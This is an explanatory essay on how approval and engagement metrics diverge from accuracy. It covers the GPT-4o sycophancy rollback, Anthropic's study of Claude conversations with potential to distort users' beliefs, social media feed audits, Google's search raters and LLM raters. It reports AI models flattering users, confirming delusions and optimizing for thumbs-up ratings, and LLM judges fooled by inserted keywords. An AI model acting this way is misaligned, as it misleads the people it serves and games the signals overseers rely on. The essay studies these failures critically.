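OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

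OpenAI published a short explanation that week and a longer one on May 2. According to the longer one, each update combines many small changes that OpenAI first tests separately. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and the model's memory of the user, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

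A rating signal can have this effect even with less than half of the total weight. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 0.5 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.13 points higher overall. If it has 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.08 points higher. Under the formula in the previous section, with an optimization pressure of 20, the odds of flattery would fall 13-fold in the first case and rise fivefold in the second.

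OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the model had been trained partly on users' approval, and the A/B tests measured approval too, so a model that had learned to flatter users would pass.

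The warning came from expert testers, OpenAI employees who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to this vague impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

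Users' reactions also helped expose the fault. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend after the release and thanked the people who had spoken up. Some users evidently recognized the flattery and objected to it, even though ratings in the earlier test had been favorable on average. An average can hide serious complaints from a minority, and people may notice a pattern over a weekend that they would miss in one reply.

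Neither account gives the size of the increase in sycophancy or results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Those cases fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that giving models a profile of the user makes them agree more often when they shouldn't. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's ordinary checks, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings.

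In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let users choose among several default personalities. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, try out some models with volunteers first, and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. The promise to block releases matters most for accuracy, because it lets OpenAI overrule good ratings on the basis of other evidence. Long-term satisfaction will still reflect only the errors that users discover, and people who enjoy flattery could choose a personality that gives them more of it.

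### Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations

OpenAI's accounts do not show which conversations users rated highly, but Anthropic has published an analysis of this kind for Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, declare that her partner is toxic, or write a breakup message that she sends word for word. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they could see only the conversations, not their effects on users' lives.

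The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. It could still have confused "mild" with "moderate", and the researchers split conversations between those two levels when they analyzed ratings.

The researchers applied the method to two datasets. The first, a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, showed how common the problem was. The second contained 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 79.8% of those ratings were thumbs-up. The table gives the frequency of severe cases in the first dataset, taken from Anthropic's summary of the research, and compares ratings in the second with the 79.8% baseline.

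| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that the distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Signs of distorted beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", sometimes followed by confrontational messages or the end of a relationship. Signs of distorted actions included regret about messages Claude drafted, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". This suggests that ratings reflect only the harms users notice. People who regretted a message rated Claude lower, while people who had adopted a false belief didn't know it and remained satisfied.

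The data illustrate this interpretation more than they test it. The software used expressions of regret as one sign of a harmful action, so the low ratings in that group are partly a result of how the researchers defined it. It also used acceptance of what Claude said as a sign of a distorted belief, and people who accept an answer tend to like it. Users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so are missing from the harmful-action group. Experiments in which researchers controlled what people knew provide stronger support. Warren and colleagues' participants withdrew much of their trust when they learned that an answer was wrong, and Jones and colleagues' students kept relying on a bad adviser when nobody told them the adviser was bad.

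It is also unclear why conversations with potential for distortion scored above the baseline. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and they probably do so more often when a conversation has gone very well or very badly. They rate whole conversations, so a user might have liked everything except the misleading part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. For example, someone asking for help after a breakup may give a thumbs-up to any sympathetic answer.

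Differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. Such differences could lower the baseline, since software questions are common on Claude and seldom carry this kind of risk, and a user can quickly see when code fails.

Timing might explain a small part of the gap. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the period, especially after May 2025, and the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 78% before June 2025 to about 83% from then on. If these conversations were twice as common in the later months, that alone would put their thumbs-up rate nearly one percentage point above the baseline for the whole period.

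The thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. A company tracking only this rate would have seen what looked like steady improvement and missed the growth in risky conversations over the same months. Much of the improvement may have been real, since the models became more capable. Sharma and colleagues cannot say what caused the growth in risky conversations. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

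Potential for distortion is not the same as harm, and some of the replies that the researchers' software flagged look useful. In one of their test conversations, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation best, and asks what sounds doable. The software classified the first reply as disempowering, but many people would call it helpful, and a thumbs-up for it would not be evidence that ratings reward harm. This objection is much weaker when a reply confirms a delusion, because the user leaves with a false belief.

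This conversation came from an experiment on Anthropic's own training signal. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that drew the most such replies in a trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these 32 times, and the researchers selected the replies that scored highest with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not show the clear preference for such replies that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The grading software was inconsistent, which may have hidden a real difference.

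### Twitter's feed and its users' stated preferences

Ratings at least record users' judgments, whereas social media companies rank posts mainly by what people do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Users can still say whether they wanted the posts they were shown.

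*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of this algorithm conducted in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

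The table shows, in standard deviations, how Twitter's selection differed from the chronological one. The political column covers only tweets that the participant considered political or social.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | not asked | +0.24 |
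| Reader's opinion of political opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm to those in a chronological feed. But the political tweets it chose were angrier and more partisan, and users wanted them less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have judged it a clear success.

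Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm made readers feel a little happier (0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds for retention and people presumably return to what makes them feel good.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore leave people less angry without informing them better about the other side.

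The researchers improved on this result by favoring the less hostile tweet, instead of choosing at random, when a reader wanted two tweets equally. The resulting feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and did not show people more of their own side. The researchers applied their own standard only where users had expressed no preference, so it did not override what anyone wanted.

The audit covered a single moment and did not measure whether tweets were true. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. A feed that could use the whole site might include civil tweets from the other political side that people would welcome.

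Similar problems appear in more recent work on X (formerly Twitter). According to Stanford University (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with ones they found more palatable, and that the resulting feed drifted away from their values. An angry reply counts as engagement, and the algorithm cannot detect that the person who wrote it would rather not have seen the post.

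### Facebook's choice between quality and visits

Facebook once measured the downside of showing people fewer posts that they disapproved of. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiment, drawing on internal documents and interviews. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Employees trained a model to predict these ratings, then moved posts it predicted users would rate bad lower in the feed.

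The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. Employees then tried a second version, which covered more posts but demoted each less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The team was still trying to reduce the visibility of objectionable posts, but the effect on visits limited how much improvement the company would accept.

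Facebook went further days after the November 2020 election, when false claims about the vote were spreading. It gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform said the company had never planned to make it permanent. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes its feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent.

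The drop in visits may also have been a poor guide to Facebook's long-term interests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), by researchers and platform employees, draws on leaks, public statements and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It describes a group of users whose feeds Facebook ranked with fewer quality measures, chiefly those against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

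YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, so a company judging only by watch time would have rejected this one.

These results partly support OpenAI's decision to look further ahead. People who click on a misleading headline discover within seconds that the article is empty, and they may visit less after this happens enough times. Readers get no such signal from a well-written false article. The Facebook and YouTube results don't show that people visit a site less because it has misinformed them.

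Abandoning engagement ranking altogether has drawbacks too. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds used for comparison also included quality measures, so the experiment does not show that engagement ranking by itself favors reliable sources.

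*When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) describes an earlier test, in which a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users engaged less and hid 50% more posts, a sign that they were annoyed, but Facebook earned more money from them.

### Asking users about individual posts

When engagement and satisfaction diverge, a platform can survey people about individual posts and train a model to predict their answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that this can improve quality. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Surveys can record dislike that doesn't show up in clicks. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limits of what Facebook allows,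 even when they say afterward that they don't like it.

Surveys about the whole product are much less useful. Most ranking changes moved overall satisfaction too little for even the largest platforms to detect reliably, and an internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy" for everyday decisions. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues found that participants penalized an AI assistant's individual refusals heavily but rated the whole assistant about the same.

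Even a question about a single post needs careful wording. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube has used options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because it produces the answers the company wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that it chose "good for the world" because the responses matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, users were endorsing a standard that the company already held, and it might have asked something else if their responses had not matched.

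Asking users thus helped Facebook show less misinformation, while training on users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. The results differed because people often stop scrolling at posts they do not value and can say so when asked, but they usually do value a flattering or falsely reassuring answer, so asking them produces another favorable rating.

Facebook employees proposed a feature called "correct the record" that would have told people when they had interacted with false news and directed them to an independent fact-check. Facebook already notified people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend this to other subjects. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed the extension because they feared that most of the notices would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. The executive in charge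 disputed this and said that the tool had not worked as well as the company had hoped.

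## Search quality raters as a measure that does not use clicks

A company that distrusts engagement metrics can pay people to judge its product instead. Google has done this for its search engine since at least 2008, when a copy of its instructions to raters leaked. Raters judge results for searches they did not make, and they follow written rules, so their scores can differ from what user behavior suggests.

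### Why clicks mislead

A searcher clicks only on results she has noticed, and she usually starts at the top of the page. A simple model separates the two steps:

P(click) = P(she looks at the result) × P(she clicks, having looked)

Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first result, a supplement shop, and 30% of those click. Only 40% look at the third result, a hospital's page, but half of those click. The shop gets clicks from 27% of searchers and the hospital from 20%. An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would leave the shop on top, where it would keep getting more clicks. Engineers can correct for this by swapping results at random to learn how often people look at each position.

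Position also affects the second step, because people trust the order of the results. Pan and colleagues (*In Google We Trust*, 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students using Google and rearranged the results for some of them. The students strongly favored links near the top, even when the text beneath them was less relevant to the question.

If the snippet shown with a search result answers the question, a satisfied searcher leaves without clicking, and she looks the same in the logs as someone who gave up. A misleading title can attract clicks without answering the searcher's question. One of Google's training examples for raters is a page whose title is a question about whether the world is about to end, but whose article is about a dead fish on a beach. People who click on it don't get an answer, but their clicks are still counted.

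Searchers also prefer some answers to others, whether or not they are true. In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White of Microsoft Research compared the answers people found to yes-or-no health questions with those that physicians agreed on. Searchers favored "yes" more than the physicians' answers warranted, and the search engine tended to favor "yes" regardless of the truth. About half of the answers people settled on were wrong, roughly the same as if they had guessed. An engine that learned from searchers' clicks would show more pages that say "yes", and correcting for position would not help, because the searchers really did prefer those pages.

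### The raters and their instructions

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that Google had about 16,000 raters in 2023, including 7,000 in North America. They all work for outside companies. They study Google's manual and take a test on it before they start. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long.

Raters judge on behalf of people who share their language and location, and Google tells them to set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics. A typical task shows a search and some of its results. The rater may grade each result twice, once for the quality of the page and once for how well it serves the person who searched.

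### Page Quality

The Page Quality scale runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps between them. Raters apply it without considering the search query. They first ask what the page is for. A page that exists to deceive or harm people is rated Lowest, as is one that contains dangerous misinformation, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer. Raters grade only the remaining pages on how well they achieve their purpose.

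That grade depends heavily on the main content, which raters judge by its effort, originality and skill and, for informational pages, its accuracy. For the top grades, Google looks for excellent content, a very positive reputation and a very high level of E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means that the writer has done the thing in question, such as using the product she reviews. Expertise is knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness is being a source that people turn to on the subject. Trust matters most, because a page can have the other three and still be dishonest, as when an experienced and expert scammer runs a financial scam.

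Raters can't settle these questions by reading the page alone. Google requires them to research the reputation of the website and, if someone else wrote the content, of the writer. One example in the manual is a shop selling children's jungle gyms. The site looks ordinary and would give a shopper no warning, but customers report elsewhere that they paid and received nothing.

The standard is stricter for subjects that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", which could seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in this category, music award winners do not, and how often to replace a toothbrush falls in between. Google suggests asking whether a careful person would consult an expert to avoid harm, or would be content to ask a friend. On these subjects, a page that gives advice may need an expert author. People without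 medical training can still produce a good page about coping with their liver cancer treatment, but information about life expectancy under each treatment should come from experts.

Since January 2025, the manual has also covered generative AI. Using AI does not by itself lower a page's grade, since someone may put a lot of work into a page made with it. A page gets the Lowest grade if nearly all of its content is copied or machine-written with little effort, originality or value to the reader, or if it is an AI-written article with an invented author. In one example, an article about praying mantises starts making statements about "praying mollies" and "praying mollusks". Google thinks a machine probably wrote it, but the page would get Lowest for its errors whoever wrote it.

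### Needs Met

The other scale, Needs Met, depends on the search as well as the result. The table gives an example from the manual for each grade.

| Grade | What the searcher wants | What the result provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Julia Child's height | The correct height, displayed prominently |
| Highly Meets | The truth about a rumor that Mentos and Coca-Cola can kill | A fact-check explaining why the rumor is false |
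| Moderately Meets | Where Virginia is | Useful information about the states that border it, but no map |
| Slightly Meets | Allergy symptoms | A news article about falling leaves that lists a few symptoms |
| Fails to Meet | The Spanish for "wedding" | "Mañana", which means "tomorrow" |

Raters can give Fully Meets only when nearly everyone who types the search wants the same specific thing. Someone who searches for "knitting" may want patterns, videos or instructions, so no single page can earn it. Before giving this grade to a result that states a fact, raters must check that the fact is correct. Google also requires accuracy for Highly Meets, and pages on medicine and science must reflect expert consensus "unless the user is clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint". A result with a very misleading title can get no more than Slightly Meets, however many people would click on it.

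Raters also judge answers that Google displays on the results page. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, the September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Marie Haynes (2025), a search consultant, counted three examples, one rated Slightly Meets and two rated Fails to Meet. When an answer on the results page has a link, the Page Quality grade applies to the linked page, not to the answer. An AI answer's grade therefore seems to depend mostly on Needs Met, and the rater has to check the text itself because there is no author whose reputation she can look up.

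### Rating two results for one search

The manual rates two results for the search "symptoms of dehydration". A rater can work through them in this order.

1. She works out what the searcher wants, which is a list of symptoms. Different people may need different details, so Highly Meets is probably the best grade available.
2. She decides how strict to be. Bad advice about dehydration could injure someone, so the strict standard applies.
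3. She opens the first page. It is about the right subject, but nothing suggests that the writer has any medical expertise, and the information is untrustworthy and possibly harmful. A page this inexpert on a medical subject belongs at or near the bottom of the Page Quality scale.
4. She considers the searcher again. Being on topic does not rescue the page, because a misleading list of symptoms is no help to someone who may be dehydrated. Under Google's rules, untrustworthy pages get Fails to Meet.
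5. She opens the second page, which is on a highly authoritative medical website and has plenty of accurate information. It deserves a grade near the top of both scales.

Click data might not distinguish these pages. Both are about dehydration, and a searcher who does not know the symptoms can't tell which list is wrong. The untrustworthy page could easily get more clicks if it ranked higher or had a more dramatic title.

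The two scales can also differ. A search for the number of octaves on a guitar returns a box with the number on a piano and a link to a good page about pianos. The linked page gets between Medium+ and High for quality, but the result gets Fails to Meet.

### From ratings to changes in ranking

Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine works. It also uses them as examples of helpful and unhelpful results when improving the engine. A rating does not change the ranking of the page that received it. Google points out that people could never rate every page on the web, so ranking by hand would be impossible.

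To test a change to its ranking software, Google can show raters results from the current and proposed versions together, which it calls a side-by-side test. It can also have raters grade individual results under each version and compare the totals. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023, according to Rijo, that Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each search. It then combines those scores across a sample of searches into a number from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this number by about half a point.

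An average like this can hide serious harm. Suppose a change lowers the score by 50 points for one search in a thousand. The overall score falls by 0.05, a tenth of the drop from losing Wikipedia. If the affected searches are about drug doses, the harm could be far out of proportion to the fall in the overall score, so Google would have to examine those searches separately to notice it.

In 2023, Google ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live traffic experiments, which led to 4,781 launches. The live experiments are A/B tests that measure things like what users click on and whether they abandon their searches, according to Google's *How Search Works* site. Most launches therefore probably had to do well on both rater judgments and user behavior, though these totals don't show which Google favored when the two conflicted.

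### How independent the ratings are

Raters score results without seeing anyone's clicks, but the search engine they evaluate learns from both the scores and the clicks. The best public evidence of this comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The value of user data was a central issue, so Google's employees had to explain how the company uses it.

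Nayak testified about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of records of what people clicked on after each search. Mehta's September 2025 opinion on remedies describes another system, RankEmbed, which uses a neural network to match searches with pages. Google trains it on raters' scores and an undisclosed share of 70 days of search logs. RankEmbed uses about a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gives better results. These results don't show that ratings can replace clicks, because the model is also better at understanding language.

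This overlap creates a problem like the one OpenAI had with GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' approval and then tested on users' approval. If a ranking model learns what raters like, and Google then asks raters whether the results have improved, the scores may rise partly because the model has learned the raters' mistakes. Using different raters and searches for the test would not solve this if both groups of raters follow the same manual and make the same mistakes.

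Although the Needs Met scale does not use clicks, it is still close to a measure of user satisfaction. Google asks raters to consider "how helpful and satisfying the result is for the users", so a Needs Met grade is largely a trained rater's prediction of how satisfied the searcher would be. The grade improves on a click because the rater has to look at the page and check important facts. Unlike a user who presses thumbs-up, the rater also has no stake in the answer, so she won't grade a page higher because it tells her she was right to quarrel with her sister.

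The rules protect searchers less when they ask for something inaccurate. Because of the exception for people "clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint", a page rejecting medical consensus can meet the needs of someone who searched for such a page. Google tells raters to mark harmfully misleading pages as Fails to Meet if the user clearly isn't looking for them, which leaves room for a better grade if the user is. This is reasonable for a historian of medicine who may need to read quack remedies, but the same rule covers a patient who hopes to avoid chemotherapy. The Page Quality grade is more useful here because it does not depend on what the searcher wanted, and a page that could put someone off lifesaving treatment should get Lowest.

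Raters also rely on Google for some of their evidence. To research a website's reputation, they search for it on Google and exclude pages from the site itself. They use the same method to check whether a page is copied. If Google ranks a misleading review site highly, a rater may find and believe it, and her score then becomes part of the measure of how well Google works. Public opinion also affects the scores because customer reviews count toward a shop's reputation, although raters must read them skeptically and ignore a site's traffic statistics.

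### Knowledge, time and disagreement

Raters don't need to know much about the subjects they rate. According to Google, a successful Page Quality rater needs experience using the web as an ordinary person, thorough knowledge of the manual, and practice. A rater who has never studied medicine can't judge a claim about blood pressure drugs from her own knowledge, so she looks for signs of expertise and for expert consensus.

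These signs are useful but imperfect. One page in the manual, about how long the flu lasts, gets a Low rating because nothing shows that the author has medical expertise. Google's explanation mentions no errors, so a correct page by an unknown author might get the same rating. Relying on expert consensus also counts against someone who disagrees with the experts and turns out to be right, although on most medical questions the consensus is a much better guide than a stranger's website.

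Checking takes time, and Google asks raters to research claims only "to the extent the task time allows". Google acknowledges that misleading information is hard to identify and that fact-checkers can't keep up with new theories. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that some contractors evaluating answers from Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes per task and earned as little as $14 an hour. Rating a chatbot's answers differs from rating search results, but some of the same companies supplied workers for both. A rater in a hurry is likely to judge a page by its professional appearance and plausible author, the cues that misled ordinary users in earlier experiments.

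Raters also disagree with one another. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had different assessors judge which documents were relevant to the same questions. Any two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. But each set of judgments ranked competing search systems in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of about 0.94, because a strict assessor is strict with every system and many individual disagreements cancel out.

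Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. Suppose individual ratings vary by about 20 points around their average, and raters tend to overrate well-designed health sites by 5 points. The average of 400 independent ratings has a random error of only about 1 point (20 divided by the square root of 400), but it is still about 5 points too high for those sites. Hiring more raters would make Google's comparisons more precise without reducing that 5-point error.

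### Language models as raters

Search companies now also use language models to rate search results. *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), by Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how the company did this for Bing. The researchers collected careful feedback from real searchers about which results were useful, then adjusted a model's instructions until its labels matched that feedback. The model's labels agreed with searchers better than outside contractors' labels did, at a fraction of the cost, and Microsoft could train better ranking models with them.

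The standard in that comparison was what searchers found useful. A model that predicts this well avoids the problem of raters who misunderstand users, but it may also reproduce the preferences that White observed. If searchers find a page more useful because it reports that a treatment works, a rater that matches them perfectly will rate it higher too. A developer who wants accurate results would have to test the model against facts instead.

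Models can also make mistakes that a person would not. In *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues found that many models tended to call a passage relevant if it contained the search terms, even when it was irrelevant. Someone who wanted a high score could therefore add those terms. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool this way.

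A current AI model could improve on human raters at checking facts, where they are weakest. It can compare every claim on a page about dehydration with medical sources, which a contractor with a few minutes cannot do. But a single model repeats the same errors across its ratings, so averaging the ratings can't remove them. These errors would be especially hard to notice if a similar model wrote the search engine's AI answers, since the rater might rate that model's mistakes as correct.

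### Pages written for the raters

Google published the full manual in 2015, after several leaks. Publication lets outsiders criticize the rules, but it also shows website owners what raters look for. Shepard's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* gives owners a scorecard based on the manual for grading their own sites. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, by someone who works on improving websites' search rankings, calls the manual an important roadmap for the trade.

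Google discourages this reading. In May 2026, its search specialist John Mueller wrote that the manual is "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). He is right in the strict sense that raters do not set the position of any page, but Google's ranking models learn partly from raters' scores, so a feature that raters reliably reward is likely to help a page rank. In October 2026, Google added an explanation of how raters judge main content to its advice for website owners, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. Haynes (2026) writes in *Google changed their helpful content guidelines to emphasize good "Main Content"* that this advice reflects the principles Google trains its ranking systems to copy.

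Whether this improves the web depends on how owners respond. An owner who hires a doctor to correct her health articles makes them more accurate and more likely to please a rater, but adding a photograph of a doctor and an impressive biography is cheaper. Google treats invented credentials as deception and tells raters to give such pages the Lowest rating, but a rater has to discover that the credentials are invented. The features that are easiest to fake will therefore lose value as evidence first. This problem affects any measure people try to raise.

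Raters judge pages, so even a perfect rater would not measure what people believe after reading them. In White's study, people often settled on a wrong answer after choosing among several results, and a grade for each page can't capture that choice. A searcher who believes the rumor about Mentos and Coca-Cola might see the fact-check, which deserves its Highly Meets rating, and click on a video of the supposed victim instead. Detecting that would require asking her what she believed before and after the search.

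## Measuring changes in users' accuracy and calibration

To find out whether a tool leaves people better informed, researchers can choose claims they know to be true or false and ask participants how likely each one is to be true. A random half of the participants then use the tool, while the others spend about as long on something unrelated. Everyone rates the claims again, and the researchers compare how much each group's ratings changed.

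Researchers need a control group because ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose a study of a false rumor admits only people who rate their belief in it above 50%. Some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if they spend the time in between discussing an unrelated topic, such as pets. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

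### Scoring stated beliefs

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Let *f* be the probability a person gives to a claim, and let *o* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Her score over *N* claims is the average squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) notes that answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If a person thinks a claim is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest of any answer she could give. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.30.

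*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method that Murphy published in 1973 for splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, researchers group together the claims to which a person gave the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that is true. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share among all the claims. It is high when the person gives different probabilities to true and false claims. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, and equals s(1 − s) if a share *s* of them is true.

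Suppose six of ten claims are true and a user thinks each of the ten is 60% likely. The table shows her scores without an assistant and after talking to one of three invented assistants. One flatters her by confirming everything, one gives good information, and one makes her doubt everything.

| Assistant | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Discernment (points) |
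|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Flattering | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Good | 80% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 50 |
| Doubt-inducing | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row. Without an assistant, the user is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the claims she holds at 60% are true, but her ratings don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. The good assistant makes her calibration slightly worse, because all the claims she now holds at 80% are true and she could be more confident in them. A researcher who measured only calibration would conclude that she was better off without the good assistant, while one who measured only her belief in the four false claims would approve of the doubt-inducing assistant, which halved that belief.

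She could easily be more satisfied with the flattering assistant than with the good one. The flattering assistant told her she was right about all ten claims and made her more confident in each. The good one contradicted her on four, and because she could not tell true claims from false ones beforehand, she has little way of knowing that its corrections were right.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

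The best-known experiments of this kind concern conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model summarized the theory in a statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They rated the statement again after a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either countered their reasons with evidence or discussed an unrelated subject.

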